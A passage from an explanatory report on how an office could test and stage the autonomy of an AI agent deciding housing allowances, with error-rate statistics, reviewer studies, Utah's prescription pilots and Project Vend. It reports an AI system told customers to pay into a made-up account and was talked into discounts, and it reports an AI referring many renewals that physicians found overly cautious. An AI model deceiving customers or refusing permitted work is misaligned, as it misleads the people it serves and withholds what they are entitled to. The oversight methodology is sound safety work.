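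The caseworker who made the old decision may have been wrong, so that decision isn't a good enough answer key. Two officers should therefore decide each application independently, without seeing the old decision or the agent's. They should start from the same incomplete file as the agent and get further papers only when they ask for them. If each officer wrongly grants or refuses 4% of applications, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 7.7% and make the same mistake on only 0.16%. The real rate of shared mistakes will be higher, since officers with the same training may misread a rule in the same way. A lawyer or an officer from another district could check some of the decisions the two officers agree on.

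Some disagreements will come from unclear instructions. When Rystrøm and colleagues labelled their sample, two people judged each paper, and the team revised its definitions three times after studying the disagreements. Even so, agreement ranged from 0.48 for fairness to 0.73 for realism, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They then kept only the papers both people agreed on. That made sense for checking a classifier, but an office that did the same would remove the hardest applications from its test. A senior officer should settle the disagreements that have a right answer. Where two competent officers can reasonably differ, the answer key should require the agent to refer the application and name the point in dispute. The office should also add decisions that applicants appealed, including those upheld.

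Graders should score the trajectory as well as the outcome, as in the tests of conduct. To score the outcome, they should compare all the records before and after the run, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. They would then notice if an agent paid the right amount but also overwrote the applicant's address.

A language model could do some of this grading if its grades match the officers' on a sample. Zhu and colleagues found that the model grading WebArena, a test of using websites, accepted empty answers for tasks with no valid answer. In METR's latest evaluation, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Officers should therefore grade the disputed applications themselves.

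A sound test also goes out of date. OSWorld tests how well agents operate a computer, and 13 of its 46 browser tasks stopped working because live websites had changed. As a result, a leading agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 points too low. The office's test will go out of date each time the rent limits change. The office can either run the old applications under the old rules or have its officers decide them again under the new ones, but the agent and the answer key must use the same rules.

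## Setting an acceptable error rate and the number of trials

The office needs to set a limit on how often the agent can make each serious error the office has named, such as refusing someone who is entitled to the allowance or telling a landlord about a tenant's claim. The limit can't be zero, because no number of trials could prove that the agent never makes the error, and caseworkers make mistakes too. The office then needs to run enough trials to show that the agent stays below the limit.

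### The present process as a benchmark

If caseworkers wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, requiring an agent to wrongly refuse no more than 0.01% could keep a worse process in place for years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery. Surgeons are known to fail fairly often at the work a robot would take over, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

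To make this comparison, the office has to measure its own error rate. Successful appeals undercount errors, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much. Human drivers' errors are also hard to count. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), cites an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. Human performance also changes over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

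The office can draw a random sample of past decisions and have two officers decide each case again, as they did for the answer key. If they find five serious errors in 500 decisions, the best estimate of the serious error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. With 50 errors in 5,000 decisions, it would run from about 0.7% to 1.3%. The sample should use decisions as they reached applicants, after any checks by supervisors, because the agent would replace the whole process.

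Even a requirement that the agent be no worse than the present process can be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a new alarm system, whose effect on risk depends on false alarms, missed alarms and how operators respond. An agent might halve wrongful refusals but double overpayments, so the office should compare each kind of serious error separately.

### When a review is worth its cost

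The office could also have a caseworker review each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. Suppose a review costs 8, a serious error costs 2,000 on average, and reviewers miss 30% of serious errors. (A trial in service would have to measure that last figure.) If the agent makes a serious error in a share p of applications, the average cost per application is 2,000p when it acts alone and 8 + 0.3 × 2,000p with review. Acting alone is cheaper if

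2,000p < 8 + 600p, or p < 8 / 1,400 = 0.57%

That is one application in 175. In general, the threshold is

p* = r / (L × (1 − m))

where r is the cost of a review, L the cost of a serious error, and m the share of errors that reviewers miss.

The threshold depends heavily on these inputs. If a serious error costs 20,000, the threshold drops to 0.057%. If reviewers miss 60% of errors instead of 30%, the threshold rises to 1%, so worse reviewers justify more autonomy. The arithmetic is right because a review that catches few errors has little value, but an office with such weak reviews should first try to improve them.

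The cost of an error is also hard to estimate. Pan and colleagues observe that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. If 99 errors cost 500 each and one costs 150,500, the average is 2,000. An office that looked at 20 such errors would probably see only ones that cost 500, and would set its threshold at 2.3%, four times what it should be.

### Why average cost is not enough

The office should set a limit on wrongful refusals first, and then choose the cheapest arrangement that meets it. At an error rate of exactly 0.57%, an agent acting alone would make about 114 serious errors a year, and reviewers would have caught 80 of them. The calculation above treats paying 160,000 for reviews as no better or worse than letting those 80 errors through. But the office would save the money while tenants bore much of the harm, and anyone who qualifies for the allowance has a right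 to it even if a review isn't worth the 8 it costs. Average cost is still a reasonable way to decide how often to check for misspelt names.

Errors can also fall mainly on one group. Suppose caseworkers make serious errors in 1% of applications of every type, or 200 a year, including six among the 600 applications from self-employed people. An agent makes only 100 a year, but 60 of them are in applications from self-employed people. Its overall rate of 0.5% is below both the caseworkers' rate and the cost threshold, but it makes serious errors in 10% of applications from self-employed people.

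The office doesn't have to choose between the agent and caseworkers, though one could argue that the agent is still better because it harms 100 fewer people. If the office sends self-employed applicants to caseworkers and lets the agent decide the rest, it can expect about 46 serious errors a year. It can find this arrangement only if it applies its limits to each group separately.

Very strict limits also have a drawback. Kalra and Paddock point out that failing to recognise a vehicle that is safer than human drivers would needlessly prolong the risks of human driving. In the housing example, each year of further testing would mean about 154 more serious errors than the mixed arrangement would produce. This is a good reason to test quickly, but it holds only if the agent's error rate is already known.

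### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes no serious errors in n trials. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, an agent with error rate p would achieve this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

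p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. If the agent makes an error or two, the office needs more trials to show that the error rate is below its limit.

| Limit on the serious error rate | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.57% | 523 | about 830 | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A 95% bound means that an agent with an error rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's error rate is below the limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other levels of confidence. For 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the 0.57% limit takes 804 trials without an error. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level the same limit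 would take only 121 trials.

A short test can reject a good agent. An agent that makes serious errors in 0.1% of trials, far below the limit, has only a 59% chance of completing 523 trials without one. If the office runs 1,100 trials and allows up to two serious errors, the same agent passes about 90% of the time, and an agent at the limit still passes only about 5% of the time.

The office must fix the number of trials and permitted errors before testing starts. If it starts again with fresh applications after each failed test, an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

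A count of zero errors is also only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If its graders notice only 80% of serious errors, the office needs 654 trials without an observed error instead of 523.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. A random sample of 523 applications would include about 16 from self-employed people. If the agent made no serious errors in those 16, its error rate for the self-employed could still be as high as 17%. To show that the rate is below 0.57%, the office would need 523 applications from that group, nearly as many as it receives in a year.

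Showing that the agent is better than caseworkers can take far more trials. For a 95% level of confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, Kalra and Paddock use

n = a × (2.487 / (h − a))²

where h is the human error rate and a is the agent's. If caseworkers make serious errors in 1% of applications and the agent in 0.8%, the office needs about 12,400 trials. If the agent's rate is 0.5%, it needs about 1,200, though the formula is rough when so few errors are expected. Both figures treat the human rate as known exactly, so the real requirement is higher.

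### Similar applications count for less

Test applications are rarely fully independent. Suppose the office runs 3,000 trials using leases from 30 large landlords, with 100 applications for each. If the agent misreads the layout of one landlord's lease, it will probably get many of that landlord's other applications wrong too.

If N is the number of trials, m the size of each group and ρ the correlation between results in the same group, the trials are worth about as much as

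N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 3,000 trials are worth 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 504. That is just short of the 523 that the 0.57% limit requires. The effect is large because each application has 99 similar ones in the test.

More applications from the same 30 landlords would hardly help, and the full sample could never be worth more than 600 independent trials. If the office instead took ten applications from each of 300 landlords, its 3,000 trials would be worth about 2,070 independent ones. Repeated runs of the same application give even more similar results than different applications from the same landlord, so running 100 applications five times each does not produce 500 independent trials.

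The formula describes the precision of an average, so it gives only a rough answer for a test in which the agent makes no serious errors. The office also can't estimate the correlation from serious errors in such a test. It can use the agent's minor errors instead, which are more common, but serious errors may cluster differently.

Pan and colleagues show how clustering can affect a conclusion. They analysed 479 cases between 2017 and 2019 in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California's roads. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected of independent events. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling slightly in a calculation that ignored this extra variance, but when the researchers allowed for it, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

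### How low a rate testing can show

The office can realistically test for an error rate of one in 175, but some industries need rates too low for any practical test to demonstrate. Civil aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

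t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, testers would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a housing office agent that has handled 3,000 applications without a serious error has a 13% chance of handling the next 20,000 without one.

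Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

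They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the failure rate fell quickly at first because common faults show up early, but the remaining faults were rare and slow to find. The extrapolation required removing 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance that two fail together is tiny. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions, in which versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because doing so would take as long as testing the whole system.

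Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. A larger fleet would need less time but the same number of miles.

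The housing office has an advantage over aircraft makers and car companies because an application that takes weeks in the office might take an agent minutes in a test, and the office can run many copies of the agent at once. Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives an input and can be tested quickly. If a system had one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, their million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second.

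The office is more likely to run short of realistic applications and reliable answers. If two officers each spend half an hour on every application, an answer key for 2,995 of them takes nearly 3,000 hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether people can trust the test software and the judgement of each result. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading that their first paper on the subject set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

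### Evidence besides random testing

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability is measurable in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The office can often make more progress by combining tests with other evidence or by reducing the harm an error can do.

Bayesian methods let the assessor include earlier evidence. The assessor states a belief about the error rate before the test, then updates it with the results. In a simple version, the earlier evidence counts as a number of clean trials. If it counts as 223, the office needs only 300 new clean trials to reach 523.

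The 223 is hard to justify. Suppose a supplier's agents have met the required limit at eight other offices. For someone who starts with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1) / (n + 2). That makes the chance of success at the ninth office 90%, provided it resembles the other eight. They conclude that such evidence helps but replaces little testing when the required failure rate is extremely low.

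The office can also test dangerous cases more heavily. Pan and colleagues describe tests that speed up the search for failures by running more tasks, corrupting the inputs or making tools fail. Suppose 5% of applications contain conflicting papers, and the office has good reason to think the agent makes serious errors at most a tenth as often on the others. If the agent handles 299 conflicting applications without a serious error, its serious error rate on those is below 1%. The bound for all applications is then 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.145%. A random sample of all applications would need 2,065 clean trials to give the same bound.

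That saving depends on the assumption about ordinary applications. If the agent has an unsuspected weakness, such as misreading a common type of payslip, a test made up of conflicting papers might miss it, so the office should also keep a random sample.

Testers can also save trials by counting milder failures that can lead to serious ones. Bishop (2016) replied to Kalra and Paddock in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that testers could count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags would still protect people in driverless cars. This reduces the requirement to about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Similarly, the office could count misread rents. But if the agent's mistakes lead to serious harm more often than a caseworker's do, a low count would be falsely reassuring.

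Limiting the harm from errors is often better than trying to prove that they are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so anything safer requires a separate protection. If the housing office capped payments, held them for a day and let only caseworkers refuse applications, it might reduce the average cost of a serious error from 2,000 to 400. The cost threshold would then rise to 2.9%, which takes only 104 clean trials to demonstrate.

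A simple safeguard may also be easier to assess than the agent. The 2011 paper distinguishes evidence that software rarely fails from evidence that it contains no faults. Carefully checking a few lines of code that block payments above 400 provides the second kind of evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how such a design can simplify the calculation. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment in one application in 200, and the blocking code has a one-in-100 chance of containing any fault, the chance that a forbidden payment goes through is at most about one in 20,000. This calculation applies only to errors that the code is meant to block.

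### Evidence after a model change

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same. A new model version may have a lower error rate and still make a serious error that the old one never made. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair, if it is a bad one, can make a program worse by any amount, so testers can be confident in the new version only after it has run for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. If the office rewrites the agent's instructions after an error at trial 400, it can't count the first 399 trials as if the new agent had passed them.

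The same applies to a changed harness. Some agents also change themselves by storing what they learn from earlier work. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change a system makes to itself as a repair, with its own version number and tests.

When it tests a new agent, the office can keep its list of serious errors, its limits, its measurements of caseworkers and its answer key, as long as the housing rules haven't changed. Evidence about unchanged software, such as the payment cap, also still applies if the new agent can't bypass it. What the office learned about difficult kinds of application can guide the new test, though a different model may make more errors on other kinds.

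It might also give the old results partial credit. If it counts the old version's 523 clean trials at a quarter of their value, they are worth about 130, and it needs 393 new ones. But the quarter is a guess because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A small change in a model's version number isn't such a measure.

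A more reliable way to reduce grading is to run both versions on the same applications. Suppose their results differ on 60 out of 2,000. If officers have already graded the old version's results, they need to grade only the new version's results on those 60 to find which serious errors it adds or removes. Where the outcomes match, software can check whether the new version also used the same registers and changed the same records. The office should add some fresh applications, in case staff have adjusted the instructions to fit the old ones.

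## Trial in service and the decision to grant autonomy

Once an agent has met its limits on old applications, the housing office can give it live ones in stages, with a little more power at each stage. Unlike tests on old files, this can show whether applicants understand the agent's letters and whether caseworkers notice its mistakes when they have 40 other files to get through.

### Four stages

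| Stage | What it can reveal | Move on when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial: the agent decides live applications, but nothing takes effect | Errors on current letters, leases and registers | Its serious error rate is below the limit for that type of application | The office changes the model, instructions or tools (back to the test files) |
| Action only after approval | How many errors reviewers catch, and how applicants respond to the agent's letters | The agent's proposals stay below the limit before anyone corrects them | A serious error gets past the reviewers |
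| Acting alone on reversible, low-value cases | Slow effects, such as debts from overpayment or applicants learning what gets through | A year of sampled cases stays below the limit, and complaints reveal no new kind of serious error | Errors in the sample reach a number fixed in advance, or the agent exceeds its authority once |
| Wider powers, one at a time | How the new cases differ from the old ones | The new power has been through the earlier stages on its own cases | Any of the above, for that power |

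Caseworkers in a shadow trial should decide each application without seeing the agent's decision, or their agreement will partly reflect its influence on them. The trial's main weakness is that the agent's letters are never sent. If the agent asks for a payslip that the caseworker didn't request, nobody learns what it would have decided after seeing the payslip.

The approval stage fills that gap, but the payment records now make the agent look better than it is, because reviewers have corrected some of its errors. The reviewers won't be there at the next stage, so the office has to judge the agent by what it proposed.

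Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 applications a year come from single tenants with one salary, complete papers and an entitlement of up to 400 a month. A shadow trial needs about 1,100 applications to show that the serious error rate is below 0.57%, with up to two such errors allowed, so the trial for this group would last a little over three months.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which is for federal employees, describes a similar progression. Its example is software that at first only suggests meeting times, then drafts an invitation for approval, then schedules the meeting, and finally reschedules it when people's calendars change. The guide also warns that an agent meant only to draft replies to service requests may start closing them, because the ticketing system treats certain replies as a resolution. A fault like this could spoil either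 of the first two stages, so the housing office should check whether opening a file or saving a draft changes anything in its own systems.

### What a person's approval is worth

Approval protects applicants only if the reviewer notices the error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of them, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given only correct suggestions.

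The trial was small, and it measured how much bad advice lowered scores, not the share of errors people caught. It also can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. But it suggests that training alone doesn't make a reviewer safe to rely on.

The design of the review seems to matter too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. In an older experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people relied less on wrong suggestions, but also liked the software less, when it made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's.

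For the housing office, this suggests that a caseworker should note the rent and income from the original papers before the agent's figures appear on screen. Rejecting a proposal should take one click, and the file should then go to a colleague. This kind of review takes longer, so the office might use it only for the steps where the agent makes most of its serious errors.

None of these experiments measures the share of errors that the office's own reviewers would miss. The office can measure it by planting errors in some of the agent's proposals and, before any money moves, removing those that reviewers approve. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 83%. At the costs used in the earlier calculation, the error rate below which review isn't worth its cost would then lie between 0.48% and 0.75%.

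Planted errors also give reviewers something to find when real errors are rare. If the agent makes a serious error in one application out of 200 and a caseworker reviews 40 a day, she will see about one a week, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare. The Government of Canada guide warns that staff under pressure may start to treat recommendations as decisions, and that their own skills may fade. It recommends having experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and comparing the results. In the housing office, this would also show whether the caseworkers still agree with one another.

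### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

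The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three stages of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals to the pharmacy itself and physicians review them all afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first stage covers only 250 patients in all, a much looser condition than the one in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

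If physicians found no serious error in 250 cases, the serious error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. The bound is weaker for wrongly approved renewals, the more dangerous kind of error. In the pilot's first months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so 250 cases would include about 180 recommendations, and the bound would be about 1.7%. If all 1,250 cases in the first two stages were free of serious errors, the bound on the overall rate would be 0.24%. However, any errors in the last 1,000 cases would have reached the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

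The 250 patients are also spread over a list of 191 drugs, from antihistamines to blood thinners, an average of little more than one patient per drug. If 20 of the patients took a blood thinner and the system made no serious error with any of them, its rate of serious errors for those drugs could still be as high as 14%.

The agreement lists measures to report at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but doesn't set a passing threshold for any of them. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason, but is not required to end it at any particular error rate.

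#### Results so far

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. When the system referred a request to a physician instead, the physician agreed with the referral in 69% of cases and found the system overly cautious in the rest. Overall, physicians agreed with about 85% of the system's decisions.

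A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physician approved about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. As reported, this procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved. A fairer check would give the second physician a random sample of all renewals, without the first physician's opinions.

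The state can reasonably defend the 91% agreement rate. Its slides for the medical licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be near the highest score any system or physician could get. But agreement would then also be too imprecise a measure to detect a serious error rate of 1%, because ordinary differences of opinion are much more common than that.

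The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they might not notice if it failed to ask about a symptom. They worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

Before the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plans matched physicians' 99.2% of the time. That is higher than 91%, but treating a new complaint is a different decision from renewing an old prescription, so a high score on the first was weak evidence about the second.

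After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reported incidents is mildly reassuring, but a patient who falls ill may not connect the illness with a renewal, and every renewal had gone through a physician.

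The system that produced these results may also soon change. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Less caution could help patients who wait too long for medicine, but it would also make the earlier reviews weaker evidence. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state said it welcomed the caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. TechTarget also reports a warning by Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

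#### The dispute over suspension

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. One concern was that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Reviewing renewals one at a time could easily miss this harm, since each may look harmless on its own. Finding it would require following the same patients over time.

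The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. It added that patients must see a physician at regular intervals, and that the system must show consistent safety before the next stage begins.

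That argument was strong while full review continued, but it doesn't support ending that review. In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). In response to the disagreement, the state set up a working group with the board and removed at least one drug from the pilot's list.

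#### Pass marks in the newer pilots

Utah's later agreements do set pass marks. Legion's system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach agreement above 98% on its first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's system, which prescribes acne creams and gels, can advance only with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are cases where the patient isn't suitable for the drug and the system must call in a physician.

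Doctronic's 91% would have missed both thresholds. Its 97%, which includes the second physician, would have met Nolla's but not Legion's. An agreement therefore has to define how to count disagreements and how many to allow.

A pass mark of 98% on 250 requests allows four disagreements. A system that physicians disagree with 3% of the time would pass about one time in eight, but it would almost certainly fail Legion's second stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000.

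Nolla's rule about hard stops is closer to what the housing office needs, because it names a serious error and allows none. But the first stage covers only 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). If five of them were unsuitable for the drug and the system caught all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. Testers could add invented unsuitable patients, as the housing office would with its written test applications. The low risk of acne creams may justify testing so few patients, but the same number would be much harder to defend for heart medicines.

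### A small shop and a taxi fleet

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic tested an agent in service, in a setting where mistakes could do little harm. A Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

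A shadow trial would have revealed the bad prices but probably not the discounts, because the agent gave those only after customers kept asking. Applicants for a housing allowance may also learn which explanations get a file through, and the office will see this only once the agent answers real people.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. The shop used newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. Because the models and the harness changed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but Anthropic gave the procedures much of the credit.

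Anthropic also appointed a second agent as the shop's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, yet the manager approved requests for lenient treatment roughly eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were Claude models, so they may well have had the same weakness. The shop's agent also nearly agreed to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, but an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. An office that plans to have one agent approve another's payments should test the approving agent with planted errors, just as it would test a caseworker.

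Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer service record. By January 2025, they had covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff and others, compares their crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

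The comparison doesn't show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the national rate. The researchers relied on more common types of crash instead, as Bishop had suggested.

These results are strong evidence for the areas where the taxis drove, but weaker evidence for a city with snow. The housing agent's record will have the same limit. After a year of granting allowances to single tenants with one salary, the office will know a lot about how the agent handles that group and very little about how it handles the self-employed.

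### What the rules require

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision to grant or refuse a housing allowance has such effects. A public office may still automate it if EU or national law authorises this and provides suitable safeguards for the applicant.

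Article 22 could still apply to the decision even if the office added a caseworker who approved everything. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score. An office that relies on human approval to comply with the law therefore also has a legal reason to check whether its reviewers ever disagree with the agent.

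The EU AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires that such systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, override or stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify that level.

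Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. Systems at the two lower levels, where effects are usually brief and reversible, may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

The Government of Canada guide adds stricter advice for agents. It recommends that a person confirm any action that approves, spends or updates records, unless its impact is demonstrably low and it is trivially reversible. It also recommends logs that the agent can't alter, a way to stop the agent from outside, and a new assessment whenever its tools, data or permissions change. A monthly payment of 400 probably wouldn't count as trivially reversible, so a Canadian office following the guide would keep the housing agent at the approval stage.

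None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, and for good reason, since a rate that is acceptable for parking permits would be far too high for refusals of housing support, and lawmakers can't list every decision. But without one, an office could comply by putting a person in front of a screen, even if it doesn't know how many errors the agent makes or how many that person catches. Utah's agreements with Legion and Nolla show that a regulator can set a number for one system doing one job. A housing office can also set its own number and write it down before the trial starts.

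### A readiness record for the housing office

The record below covers one version of the agent, with a fixed model, instructions and tools. All the figures are invented, and the record assumes that national law allows automated grants. The office considered two powers and granted one.

| | Power granted: award an allowance | Power refused: reject an application |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted decision | Award up to 400 a month to a single tenant with one salary and complete papers | None; the agent passes the file to a caseworker with its reasons |
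| Limit on serious errors | 0.57% of awards | 0.1% of rejections |
| Test on old files | 1,200 applications, two serious errors; rate below 0.53% | 400 rejections, three wrong; rate could be 1.9% |
| Shadow trial, four months | 1,300 applications, one serious error; rate below 0.37% | 600 proposed rejections, nine wrong; rate could be 2.6% |
| Approval stage, three months | 1,000 proposals, one serious error, which a reviewer caught; reviewers caught 28 of 40 planted errors | Not tried |
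| Remaining doubts | One landlord supplied 15% of the leases; few letters were in languages other than the main two; rent limits change in January | Whether the agent misreads the same rule as the caseworkers who wrote the answer key |
| Limits enforced by software | Cap of 400; no more than 25 awards a day; one-day hold before payment; read-only registers; ordinary software does the calculation | The agent has no access to the reject function |
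| Monitoring | Caseworkers decide 100 random cases a month again without seeing the result; staff track complaints and the waiting time of applicants whose files the agent refers | The agent's proposed rejections remain in a shadow trial |
| Appeal route | The notice states that software made the award; the tenant can have a caseworker decide the amount afresh, and payments continue meanwhile | The ordinary appeal against a caseworker's decision |
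| Events that withdraw permission | Two serious errors in a month's sample: back to approval. Any attempt to exceed authority: stop at once. New model, instructions, tools or housing rules: back to the test files. No renewal after 12 months: permission ends | Not applicable |
| Person responsible | Head of allowances, who can switch the agent off; if the post is vacant, the agent stops | Head of allowances |

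Tenants need to be able to appeal awards as well as rejections, because a tenant who gets 300 when the rules give 380 has in effect had part of her application rejected. She may not realise it, so the notice should show the rent and income the agent used.

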